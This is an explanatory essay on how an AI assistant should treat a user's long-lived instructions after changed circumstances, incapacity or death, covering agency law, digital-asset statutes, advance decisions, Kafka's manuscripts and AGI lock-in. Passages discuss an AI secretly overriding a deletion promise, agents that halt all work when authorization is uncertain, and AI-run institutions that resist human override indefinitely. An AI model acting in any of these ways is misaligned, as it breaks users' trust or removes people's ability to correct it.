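Banks have a separate rule. Under the Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code's *Death or incompetence of customer*, which follows the national model, a bank may go on paying until it knows of the customer's death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. A doctor's opinion that the customer lacks capacity doesn't stop the bank, because only a court's finding counts. Even a bank that knows of the death may pay the customer's existing checks for ten days after it. If Maria wrote a check on 27 May and died the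 next day, her bank could pay it until 7 June unless someone claiming an interest in the account ordered it to stop.

That ten-day allowance doesn't extend to electronic payments. The New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) has the same knowledge rule for payment orders but no extra days. An amendment effective 3 June 2026 changed the form in which a customer may cancel an order, but not the rule on death. These provisions mainly cover wire transfers. Most other electronic payments from a consumer's account, probably including Maria's rent, come under federal law and the bank's terms, so the assistant should have a copy of those terms.

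If the customer and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, a cancellation has to pass it unless the bank waives that requirement. The cousin therefore can't cancel a wire transfer in Maria's name. But anyone can tell the bank that she has died, and the bank's authority to pay ends once it knows. The assistant's provider should report a confirmed death to the bank at once, because a payment can remain valid there after the assistant has lost its authority to order it.

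### Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

An AI assistant in the bookkeeper's place may not count as an agent in law. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's official comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment dates from 2006 and is limited to programs "at present". Kolt also cites scholars who disagree, including one who argues that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when a person uses it as one.

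*Agents Aren't Agents* argues against that view on grounds that would hold even if the law recognised AI systems as persons. Agency law keeps human agents loyal by threatening their money and reputations, and a model has neither. A model also can't give its user undivided loyalty, because its trainer, the company hosting it and the developer of the app all give it rules, some of which override the user's instructions.

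The company behind the software can be an agent, though. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a provider whose system spends customers' money may owe them an agent's duties, depending on its terms and how it presents itself. The provider might try to avoid those duties by calling itself an independent contractor. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that a company selling AI screening software had acted as employers' agent. That same year, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

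A more recent ruling treated the software as the user's tool. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon's website, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that this depended on the agent running in a browser on the user's own machine. Wu would ask who the agent was acting for, wherever the software ran. The court left open what would happen if the provider had more control, so the ruling may not cover Maria's assistant, which probably runs on its provider's servers. The case was also about computer hacking law, so it doesn't settle who must hear of Maria's death.

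The answer matters because modern agency law depends heavily on notice. If the provider is Maria's agent, notice to the provider ends its authority. If the assistant is only her tool, there is no agent to notify, and whether a payment stands depends mainly on what the bank knew. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes attributing an AI system's conduct to an identifiable human principal, but Maria, the obvious principal, is dead after 28 May.

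Suppose the cousin writes to the mailbox that the assistant reads, and no employee of the provider ever sees the email. A human bookkeeper who read it would have notice, but it is much less clear that the company does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, a business can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it, but receiving a record isn't the same as knowing what is in it. If the cousin instead writes to the company that trained the model, the news may never reach the company that holds Maria's account.

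Maria's provider could remove much of this doubt by listing in its terms an address for reporting a death, logging when each report arrives, and having software block further payments once the provider has confirmed the death. These steps fit Desai and Riedl's suggestion that engineers treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and enforce the law's limits in the software an agent uses to reach other services.

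*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that states should go further. It notes that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The paper proposes a register linking every AI system to a legal person, and software that checks each act against the law in force at that moment. These checks would help with a ten-year instruction, because the law may change several times before the assistant acts on it.

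No form of notice works if nobody can receive it. Hu and Fangting imagine a family who have a death certificate, a will and a court order but nowhere to send them, because the dead man's agent runs on a blockchain that no company controls. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise concludes that models based on ownership or guardianship fail when nobody can identify a human sponsor, and treats this as a reason to give such systems their own legal status. Maria's assistant has a provider, so her family can start by contacting it.

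### What can take effect after death

Under agency law, the assistant never has authority to carry out Maria's instruction to delete the diaries after her death. It may act on the instruction only once it has notice that she has died, and that notice ends its authority as her agent. If Maria wants something to happen after her death, she needs a legal arrangement that doesn't depend on agency.

People usually use a will to leave instructions for after their death. The will takes effect when the person dies, and a court then gives the personal representative authority to carry it out. In a trust, the trustee becomes the legal owner of the property and holds it for someone else's benefit. The trustee doesn't act as an agent of the person who set up the trust, so that person's death needn't end the arrangement. A person can also make a contract in which a service provider promises to delete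 certain files after the person's death.

Her personal representative can't keep giving her brother $900 a month for rent just because she used to, since the money now belongs to the estate. If she had wanted the help to last until the end of 2036, she could have left him $38,700 in her will, which covers the 43 payments from June 2033, or put that sum in a trust that pays his landlord each month.

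Wills have stricter signing rules than most documents. Traditionally, the person signs on paper in front of two witnesses. Maria's cryptographic signature and timestamps would be good evidence of who signed and when, but they wouldn't replace the witnesses. The assistant couldn't make a will for her either. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's act has no effect if the law requires the principal to do it personally, as it does for making a will.

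Utah adopted the Uniform Electronic Wills Act in 2020. It allows an electronic will if the will is readable as text when Maria signs it and two witnesses also sign, in person or by video. A voice message to the assistant would not qualify because it isn't readable as text. Utah courts can excuse a defect if clear and convincing evidence shows that the person meant the document to be a will, so a typed message to the assistant might count, but her family could have to go to court to find out.

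The electronic wills law didn't cover trusts, powers of attorney or advance healthcare directives. The National Law Review's *Utah Enacts Uniform Electronic Estate Planning Documents Act* (2026) describes the statute that filled this gap on 6 May 2026, making Utah the seventh state to allow fully digital estate planning. The assistant should therefore record where and when Maria signed a document, as well as its contents.

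### When directions about an account conflict

Most US states also have a law on what happens to a dead person's digital files, based on the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015). The act covers files and messages held by online services. A direction that the user gave through an online tool, such as Google's or Apple's, takes priority over one in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record. If there is neither, the service's terms apply.

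Utah's version is *User direction for disclosure of digital assets* (Utah Code, 2024). Suppose Maria uses her provider's online tool in 2027 to specify that nobody may see her diaries. In 2034 she signs a will that lets her executor read all her digital files. After her death, the executor asks for the diaries.

| What Maria left | What governs | Does the executor get the diaries? |
|---|---|---|
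| The 2027 tool setting and the 2034 will | The tool setting, if she could always change it | No |
| The will, and terms that bar access by others | The will | Yes |
| Only terms that bar access by others | The terms | No |
| No direction, and terms that don't cover the question | The Act's default rules | Probably |

In the first row, an old setting overrides a newer will. The commission reasons that a tool gives the clearest evidence of what the user wanted for those particular files. But Maria may have forgotten a box she ticked seven years earlier, and she may have spent an hour discussing the will with a lawyer. If she wants the will to control access, she has to change the setting too.

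The result is less certain if the tool didn't let her change the setting later. In that case, the setting doesn't automatically override the will. But the provision that gives effect to wills covers users who haven't used a tool. Since she has used one, a court would have to decide.

The default rule in the last row works against someone who keeps private diaries. An executor can read the contents of Maria's emails only if she consented or a court orders it, but can obtain most other stored files unless she prohibited it. The executor sends the provider a written request, the death certificate and proof of appointment. The provider may also ask for a sworn statement that the estate needs the files. A diary typed into a document would probably count as an ordinary file, but if Maria dictated it in messages to the assistant, the stricter rule for communications might apply.

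Her original instruction may help even without a will. The Act gives effect to a prohibition in any "other record", which includes electronic text, and "delete my diaries when I die" strongly implies that nobody should read them. That doesn't oblige the provider to delete them, because the Act's provisions on users' directions deal only with disclosure, although its preface mentions deletion. A valid direction to delete needs another basis, such as the provider's promise in a contract or a clause in the will telling the personal representative to have the diaries destroyed. Maria would be safest with both, along with a tool setting that bars disclosure in the meantime.

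Even then, the personal representative may have to wait if relatives are contesting the will, because the diaries could be evidence and destroying them could break the law. Maria also can't order the deletion of her brother's half of the journal they wrote together.

### Other countries

The law of England and Wales has a similar effect on agents but works differently. At common law, an agent's authority ends as soon as the principal dies. The Powers of Attorney Act 1971 protects agents, and people who deal with them, if they didn't know that the power had ended. A lasting power of attorney, like a durable power in Utah, continues if the principal loses capacity but ends at the principal's death.

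The law there is less complete for digital files. Green reports in *Who owns our digital afterlife?* that December 2025 legislation formally recognised digital assets as property. This helps an executor claim cryptocurrency but doesn't create a right to enter Maria's accounts. Edina Harbinja, a law professor Green interviewed, said UK lawyers struggle to advise clients on these questions.

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't cover dead people's data, and its preamble lets member states make their own rules for that data. Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) add in *From bones to bytes* that the EU's AI Act gives the dead no rights either. The EU also has no power to harmonise who inherits what, so what happens to Maria's diaries could differ from country to country.

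France may have the most useful rule for her. Its data protection act lets anyone leave directions on keeping, deleting or disclosing their personal data after death, change them at any time, and name a person to carry them out. A direction to a particular service needs specific consent, so accepting the general terms isn't enough. Unlike the American act, the French act expressly covers deletion.

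In Germany, heirs have a stronger position. Green describes a 2018 case about a 15-year-old girl killed by a train in Berlin. Her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had taken her own life. Facebook refused, citing her privacy and the privacy of people who had written to her. Germany's highest civil court ruled that the account passed to her heirs like letters or a diary, whatever Facebook's terms said. So in Germany, Maria's diaries would normally go to her heirs unless she had left valid instructions to the contrary.

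Harbinja is working with the European Law Institute on a model law under which assets such as cryptocurrency would pass to heirs in the usual way. Personal material wouldn't count as property, and heirs would get access to it only if the dead person hadn't decided otherwise. In her research, most people wanted to give access to those they trusted, who weren't always their heirs.

### The house, and the limits on control by the dead

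"Never sell the family house" is the instruction the law is least willing to enforce for ever. As a message to an assistant, it stops binding anyone once the provider has notice of Maria's death. Her personal representative then decides what happens to her half of the house, within the limits of her will. If the will forbids a sale, the representative should normally comply. If she told only the assistant, the representative may take her wish into account but doesn't have to follow it.

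Maria's debts must be paid before anyone inherits. Suppose her half of the house is worth $250,000, her other property is worth $60,000, and she owes $200,000. Using the other property to pay her debts leaves $140,000 unpaid. Unless the family can find that money elsewhere, the representative may have to sell her half or borrow against it, regardless of the will. Her sister, who owns the other half, can also ask a court to divide the property, which for a single house usually means selling it.

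A flat ban on selling also tends to fail when someone inherits the house outright. Courts have long disliked gifts that make a person the owner but deny them the power to sell, partly because such bans can keep property from people who would use or repair it.

A trust can hold the house for longer, but traditional law limits how far ahead Maria can plan. Under the common-law rule against perpetuities, every future interest in the property must be certain from the start to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when she created the interest. If she chose a newborn niece who lived to 90, the limit would be 111 years. England and Wales now use a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts. Utah allows 1,000 years, and some states have abolished the limit for many trusts.

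Courts can also refuse to carry out instructions that would waste property. In *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust*, a Missouri case from 1975, a woman's will directed her executor to demolish her house and sell the land. The house and land were worth about $40,000, but the estate would have received only roughly $650 after the demolition. Neighbours sued, and the court blocked the demolition as contrary to public policy. Deleting private diaries destroys much less of value to other people, so a court would have less reason to interfere.

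A very long trust also doesn't guarantee that the house stays in the family. If the roof is failing and the trust has no money to repair it, the trustee can ask a court to permit a sale on the ground that Maria didn't foresee the problem. She could make the court's decision easier by explaining in the trust document why she wanted to keep the house. A judge would treat a wish to give her brother somewhere to live very differently from a wish to preserve the building.

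## Judging whether an old instruction still reflects the person's wishes

Suppose Maria is alive, and in the seventh year her brother buys a flat. He lets it to a tenant for $1,400 a month and keeps living in his rented flat. He still owes his landlord $900 a month, Maria's signature still passes verification, and her authorization log contains no withdrawal. But Maria may not want to pay his rent now that he earns rent from a flat of his own.

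Under the agency rule on changed circumstances, the assistant's authority ends once it should reasonably conclude that the person who gave an instruction no longer wants it followed. The rule doesn't include a method for reaching that conclusion. Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient who can no longer make decisions refused a treatment years earlier, and courts and researchers have studied such cases in detail.

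### How English law tests an old medical decision

In England and Wales, an adult can make an advance decision to refuse a particular treatment in case they later lose the capacity to refuse it. If the decision is valid and covers the situation, doctors normally have to follow it even if the patient will die. It needs no renewal (Ruck Keene, 2026, *Advance Decisions*), so in theory it can last indefinitely. Section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists what can stop it from taking effect, including two kinds of change.

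An advance decision isn't valid if the person has later done anything "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness who once refused blood transfusions in writing, then converted to Islam and married a Muslim man, but forgot to destroy the document. An advance decision also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that the person didn't anticipate something that would have affected it, such as a new medicine that makes treatment much less burdensome.

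In *Re PW*, Poole (2021) had to apply the rule on conduct during an overnight telephone hearing that ended at 3.25 a.m. Mrs W was 80 and had dementia and a stomach tumour that could bleed fatally at any moment. In 2001, as a Jehovah's Witness, she had signed a refusal of blood in all circumstances, and she never withdrew it. In 2020, however, she gave her four children a power of attorney over most of her medical care without mentioning blood, although she knew they were hostile to her religion. The next year she had a do-not-resuscitate notice removed from her records, again without mentioning blood. On the afternoon before the hearing, she told a doctor that she would accept "clean" blood to save her life, then refused it half an hour later.

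The judge interpreted three words in the Act. "Done" includes speech, and covers what a person does both before and after losing capacity. "Clearly" means that a court shouldn't strain to find an inconsistency. "Fixed" means that wavering may be enough. He held that the refusal was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in Mrs W's best interests. The evidence was fairly close, though. She had attended her congregation's meetings until very recently, and her power of attorney excluded life-sustaining treatment, as one might expect of someone who thought she had already settled that question.

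Ruck Keene describes a narrower reading, under which only conduct before the person lost capacity counts. This reading would be easier to apply, but it could require doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it.

In *Re AB*, Poole (2025) considered the rule on unforeseen circumstances. A 43-year-old man had apparently signed a refusal of life-prolonging treatment a month before a cardiac arrest severely damaged his brain. Nobody showed it to his doctors for almost four months, and by the time of the hearing they had kept him alive for a year. His family disputed whether he had written the document, and the judge left that question for a later hearing. If he did write it, he may not have foreseen the delay, but the judge was certain that the delay would only have reinforced his decision. An unforeseen event therefore counts against an old instruction only if it is likely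 to have changed the person's mind.

A person also can't exclude these tests through the wording of an advance decision. Mrs W's form included a term keeping it in force until she revoked it in writing, and the judge held that the term was unenforceable. If Maria's record requires a signed entry to withdraw the rent instruction, the assistant should still treat other evidence that she has changed her mind as a reason to ask her.

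An expiry date can also end an instruction that the person still wants followed. Ruck Keene recounts the case of XB, a man with motor neurone disease who had made an advance decision to refuse treatment. The form had a box marked "valid until", and a professional had filled in a date without discussing it with him. The court heard the case days before that date, when he could no longer make a new decision. The judge found that he had never agreed to a time limit, so his refusal remained in force. An end date suits Maria's rent instruction while she can renew it, but she shouldn't put one on an instruction meant to apply when she can no longer do so.

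### Applying the tests to Maria's rent instruction

Section 25 contains five questions that the assistant can adapt.

| Question | Provision | When the brother buys a flat |
|---|---|---|
| Can Maria decide now? | 25(3) | If so, ask her |
| Is this the act she described? | 25(4)(a) | Paying his landlord is, but paying his mortgage isn't |
| Do the conditions she set still hold? | 25(4)(b) | Yes, if her only condition was that he rents his home |
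| Has something happened that she didn't foresee and that would have changed her decision? | 25(4)(c) | That depends on why she was paying |
| Has she done anything clearly inconsistent with the instruction? | 25(2)(c) | Her later messages and plans may show this |

The order matters because an advance decision has no effect while the patient can still choose. Maria's assistant can usually find out what she wants by telling her that her brother has bought a flat and asking whether to continue. The other questions help it judge when to ask, and help whoever has to decide if she can't answer.

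Suppose Maria has had a stroke and can't be asked. If her brother is renovating the new flat and will move in after four months, she would probably still have wanted to pay his rent until then, even if she didn't foresee the purchase. If he lets the flat to a tenant, the answer depends on why she was helping him. If she wrote in 2027 that she would pay "until he's back on his feet", the rental income may mean he has reached that point. The assistant would also need to know about his mortgage, because $1,400 in rent, for example, would leave him only $100 a month after $1,300 in repayments. But if she was paying because he had given up his job to nurse their mother, the purchase matters little. The rent instruction should therefore include a sentence explaining why she gave it.

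The assistant should interpret her conduct just as carefully. If she joked at his housewarming that he should be paying her rent now, that wouldn't be clearly inconsistent with the instruction. It would be different if, before her stroke, she had drawn up next year's budget, left out the rent and promised the same $10,800 to a niece. The assistant needs much less evidence to ask Maria a question than to treat the instruction as over. In *Re AB*, the judge advised doctors to ask family and friends whether anything cast doubt on an advance decision before relying on it, but also required anyone who challenged its authenticity to give reasonable grounds. Similarly, Maria's sister shouldn't be able to reopen the instruction about the house every month just by saying that people change.

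### How often people change their minds

People's wishes change, and the best evidence comes from seriously ill patients. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that recorded the wishes of 5,711 patients at least twice. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. A 2014 review found more stability, with about 30% of patients changing their wishes, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

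Part of the difference comes from how researchers count changes. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changed back, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Under that definition, more interviews find more change. If each patient has a 10% chance of changing their answer between one interview and the next, two interviews will find a change in 10% of patients and seven will find at least one in 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). In the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional assessment. The review therefore shows that many patients waver, but it doesn't give the chance that a document will be wrong when a doctor needs it.

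Studies with longer follow-up didn't find significantly more change, though 15 studies are too few to rule out a connection. Individual studies linked changes to patients' health, their mood and how well they understood their prognosis. Murali and colleagues also mention a study in which researchers asked dying patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their condition. In another study, researchers asked participants about their goals only twice over six years, and fewer than a quarter changed them. For Maria's assistant, this suggests that a major event, such as an illness or her brother's purchase, is a better reason to check an instruction than its age. The yearly review is still useful because the assistant may not hear of every event.

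Some wishes may also be steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed 82 frail older people for 24 weeks, with 64 remaining at the end. Among those with complete answers, only 61% gave extending life the same importance throughout, while at least 80% did so for each of comfort, independence and three other aims. Murali and colleagues found that goals changed about as often as preferences for particular treatments, so Maria's broad aims may not be steadier than her specific instructions. It is safer to record both, because a specific instruction is easier to follow and the aim behind it helps when circumstances change.

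Maria shouldn't take 30% or 50% as the chance that she will change her mind about her brother's rent, because those figures come from patients making medical decisions. Her wishes about money may be much steadier than a cancer patient's wishes about treatment, or they may depend on how well she gets on with her brother.

### How well other people and computers guess

If Maria can't answer, someone else has to judge what she would want. In medicine, this is called substituted judgment. A representative, usually a relative, tries to choose as the patient would. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Researchers can measure how well people answer the factual question.

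*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that put 151 hypothetical scenarios to patients and separately asked their representatives to predict the patients' answers. Across 2,595 patient-representative pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the representatives were right 68% of the time, a figure *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports. Representatives whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. For scenarios involving dementia or other cognitive impairment, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%.

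Talking beforehand does not reliably help. The 68% review found no significant improvement from earlier discussions, although a 1994 study of 50 pairs found a large one. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 paper on older couples, notes that these discussions mainly seem to make representatives less likely to answer that they don't know. Relatives may also draw on their own values. In October, Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reported a study in which representatives' own views about life with dementia seemed to influence the treatment they recommended. Maria's sister could sincerely believe that Maria would now sell the house because she would sell it herself.

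A computer could instead guess what an incapacitated patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this idea mainly to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed in 2014 to survey many people about their characteristics and treatment preferences and base the predictions on the results. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version built with machine learning, which used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and were more accurate than the participants' partners.

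This result is modest and covers only one question. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 65% of the time without using any information about the patient. The models also predicted survey answers, and a patient might answer differently in hospital.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a language model trained on one person's messages wouldn't help, even if it might capture more about them. If the messages contain good evidence of what the patient wanted, people can read them directly, in context. Otherwise, the model fills the gap with what similar people tend to want and presents the result as the patient's own view. The same goes for digital replicas, which are most useful for pointing people to the original messages.

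A guess also has to compete with the instruction itself. Suppose there is a 75% chance that Maria's old instruction still reflects her wishes, and her sister, who is right 68% of the time whichever answer is true, says that it doesn't. The probability that the instruction still stands becomes

(0.75 × 0.32) / (0.75 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.68) ≈ 59%

The instruction is still a slightly better guide than the sister's guess. At this level of accuracy, her guess would outweigh the instruction only if the chance that it still reflected the person's wishes had already fallen below 68%. If a second relative agreed with her, their shared opinion could outweigh the instruction, but not if they had formed it together.

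### Dworkin and Dresser on a contented patient with dementia

A person's earlier and present wishes can conflict even when everyone knows both, so better predictions wouldn't resolve every case. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about such a case in the 1990s. It concerned Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described in a journal. Margo painted the same picture every day, enjoyed her sandwiches and opened her mystery novels at random pages. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

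In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would almost certainly cure. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. In his view, Margo's earlier convictions still have authority over how her life should end because she can no longer form new ones. He accepted that people might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but argued that treating her would violate her autonomy.

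Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia: Elegant Theory, Questionable Policy* (1995) that doctors should treat Margo. She doubted Dworkin's assumption that most people plan their lives as a coherent story. A healthy person may also know little about dementia and imagine only misery, and by the time she could learn otherwise, she can't revise the document. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia changes someone so much that the earlier Margo had no more right to decide for the present one than for a stranger. Either way, the present Margo would enjoy more years of life.

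One problem with the argument from identity is that if Margo were a different person, her savings and marriage would presumably belong to someone who no longer existed. Dresser's point about ignorance is harder to dismiss, although it applies less to someone who had nursed a parent with dementia for years before signing. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later argued that many patients in earlier stages can still value things, such as being useful or close to their family, even if they can't plan how to pursue them. On that view, doctors have to find out what a patient still cares about before deciding that only her past convictions count.

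English law leaves Margo's case uncertain. If she said clearly that she wanted to live, a court could treat this as inconsistent with her refusal. Enjoying sandwiches is much weaker evidence. In *Re AB*, the judge gave no weight to the patient's occasional smiles, but he couldn't have had any thoughts about his advance decision, whereas Margo might. A court could also ask whether she had foreseen being happy. Ruck Keene warns that a similar argument about unforeseen wishes comes "perilously close to replacing [the patient's] autonomy with paternalism".

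The same disagreement could arise over Maria's house. Suppose she has dementia and lives happily in a care home that costs $7,000 a month, and her other money is about to run out. Selling her half of the house would raise $250,000, enough for almost three more years in the care home. If it isn't sold, she must move to a cheaper one. Dresser's approach favours selling. Dworkin's depends on why Maria wanted to keep the house. If it stood for her family and what she had made of her life, Dworkin would give her instruction great weight. If she only wanted her brother to have somewhere to live, his new flat may have removed the reason, and the two approaches would agree. Whoever holds her power of attorney must decide, but the assistant can tell them what Maria said about her reasons.

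### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

Maria's instruction to delete her diaries raises a different question, because after her death there will be no present Maria whose interests could compete with it. Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, since we no longer exist once it arrives. If he was right, it seems that her brother could publish the diaries without harming her.

The philosopher George Pitcher argued in 1984 that when someone is harmed after death, the victim is the person who was once alive. If Maria spends her life keeping a secret and her brother reveals it a week after the funeral, her efforts were going to fail all along, though she didn't know it. His act doesn't cause anything in the past, but it makes it true that she was a woman whose secret would come out, just as a war next year could make it true that today's peace treaty will fail. Joel Feinberg defended a similar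 view and compared such harms to a betrayal that the victim never discovers.

Critics reply that an undiscovered betrayal still happens to someone who exists and might find out. They also doubt that a person can be worse off on Tuesday because of something that happens years later. The dispute is about whether harm has to affect a person's experience, or whether it is enough that something they cared about goes badly.

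Other reasons to respect Maria's wishes don't depend on harm to her. The provider may have promised to delete the diaries, and a promise doesn't obviously lapse because the person who received it can't complain. Respecting such wishes also benefits living people, who can write honestly in a diary only if they trust others to honor requests like hers. This gives the assistant a reason to delete the diaries even if Epicurus was right, but it allows for exceptions, for instance if the diaries contained evidence that would free an innocent prisoner.

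### Kafka's manuscripts

When Franz Kafka died in 1924, his friend and executor, the writer Max Brod, found two notes asking him to burn Kafka's unpublished papers. Brod published *The Trial*, *The Castle* and *Amerika* instead.

Brod disobeyed Kafka's written instructions to destroy the papers, but claimed to have respected his wishes. He said that when Kafka showed him one of the notes in 1921, he told Kafka he wouldn't carry it out. Kafka never chose another executor, so Brod concluded that he wasn't fully determined to have the papers destroyed. Brod also pointed to Kafka's later willingness to publish. Kafka did spend his last months preparing a new collection of stories, but he may still have wanted his unfinished novels burned.

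The conversation in 1921 is better evidence, although Brod was the only witness and wanted to publish the books. Kafka may also have trusted nobody else, or have hoped that Brod would relent once Kafka was dead. The quality of the novels shows what readers would have lost, which is a reason for disobeying Kafka, but it isn't evidence that he secretly wanted to be disobeyed.

Maria's assistant would have no such defence if it had told her that it would delete the diaries. If its provider intends to make exceptions for papers of great historical value, the provider should tell her while she can still choose another way to destroy the diaries. It should be especially careful because the same AI model might hold millions of people's private papers, whereas Brod made a single decision about a man he had known for over twenty years. Nobody could rely on a model that looked for hidden reluctance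 in every request to delete something.

But strict obedience has a drawback too. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* observes that a faithful agent would have burned Kafka's manuscripts. It describes trustees, courts and disobedient friends like Brod as a safety valve, because they adapt the instructions of the dead to the circumstances of the living. Nobody could override the agents it imagines, so they would remove that safeguard.

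### Instructions that AI could enforce for millions of years

Even an obedient person carrying out an instruction will eventually die, and their successor may understand it differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can, would remove this limit. They conclude that AGI could make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

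Their argument starts with the point that errors in digital storage needn't accumulate, because software can compare copies and correct them. Suppose each copy of a text has a 1% chance per year of an error at a given bit, independently of the others, and software restores the majority version every year. The majority would be wrong about that bit roughly once in 3,400 years with three copies, and once in two billion years with eleven.

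The institution has to apply its goals to new situations. A written constitution is open to reinterpretation, but the institution could also store the AI systems that understood its goals at the start. If later systems disagreed about a case, it could run the original ones and ask them. AI staff wouldn't age, and the institution could test each replacement against its predecessors before giving it any power.

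The remaining threats to the institution are enemies and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. It could then prevent rebellions and keep copies in many places so that no single accident would destroy it.

One objection is that this requires extraordinary reliability. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its annual risk of failure to about one in 1.4 million. Nobody has experience of an organisation that safe, and a single design flaw could affect all the copies at once. Finnveden and colleagues can reply that the risk needn't be constant, because an institution that survived its early years might learn to remove most of the remaining dangers.

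Interpretation is harder because when the original AI systems answer questions their makers never considered, they might be making new decisions rather than discovering what the goals had always meant. If someone asked in the year 50,000 whether a simulated building counted as Maria's "house", a stored model would give a consistent answer, but there might be no fact about what Maria had wanted. Consistency may be enough for lock-in, but it doesn't show that an instruction still reflects a person's wishes.

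The argument also assumes that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend and verify that it has them. If they make a subtle mistake, the same methods would preserve it. Lock-in requires an institution that can maintain itself. The agents in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* would depend on people to maintain the blockchain they run on, so they are in a weaker position than the self-sufficient institution in *AGI and Lock-In*.

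Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in could be feasible, which doesn't make it desirable. A stable institution might protect human rights for as long as it lasted, or preserve one generation's prejudices. Legal limits on perpetual trusts reflect an old worry about the dead controlling the living, but an institution could be powerful enough to ignore the courts that enforce those limits. Its founders could reduce the danger by fixing a procedure for changing the goals instead of the goals themselves, though they would have to decide who may use that procedure. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* lets each person name a group of descendants, a court or a community that can shut their agent down. Maria could similarly write that her sister and brother may together end the instruction about the house once her reasons for it no longer apply.

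## Deciding whether to act, pause or refuse

On the day the rent is due, the assistant may have Maria's valid signature, a log with no record of her withdrawing the instruction, and an unconfirmed email from a cousin saying she has died. If it waits until it is certain, the rent will be late, so it needs a procedure that settles clear cases at once and weighs the harm a mistake could do in the others.

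### The checks in order

| | Question | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the law ended the assistant's authority? | If the provider has notice of Maria's death or permanent loss of capacity, stop and hand over to whoever is now legally in charge |
| 2 | Is the instruction in the original record? | If only the assistant's notes contain it, ask Maria first |
| 3 | Did Maria give it? | If someone forged it, refuse and warn her |
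| 4 | Does the log contain a later change, withdrawal or end date? | If so, follow the latest valid entry |
| 5 | Does it cover this exact act? | If the payee, amount or purpose is new, ask about the difference |
| 6 | Does any new message or event cast doubt on it? | If not, act |
| 7 | How much doubt remains, and what would each mistake cost? | Act, wait or choose something in between |

In most months nothing has changed, so the assistant gets as far as question 6 and pays.

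*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order for approving any agent's actions. Absolute prohibitions apply first, then low-risk actions are approved automatically, and a person decides the rest. Because the prohibitions apply first, automatic approval can't override them.

The legal question comes first for the same reason. Suppose the registry has confirmed Maria's death, and her brother will lose his flat if August's rent doesn't arrive. Losing the flat would seriously harm him, but the money now belongs to Maria's estate, and the assistant has no right to spend it, even for a good purpose. The assistant should tell the brother and the personal representative about the due date the same day.

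The diary instruction has to pass the same check. Without the provider's promise to delete the diaries or a request from the personal representative, the assistant stops at the first question.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) more strictly forbids any outside action while authorization is unknown, though the agent may still ask for authorization. This rule suits a power that nobody has clearly granted. But some doubt always remains about a ten-year-old instruction, so under this rule anyone could stop the rent payments by questioning the instruction in an anonymous email.

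### How sure the assistant has to be

Question 7 calls for the same kind of calculation as a request to stop. The assistant needs three quantities:

- p is the probability that the instruction is in force and covers this act.
- W is the cost of acting on the instruction if it isn't in force.
- M is the cost of failing to act on it if it is.

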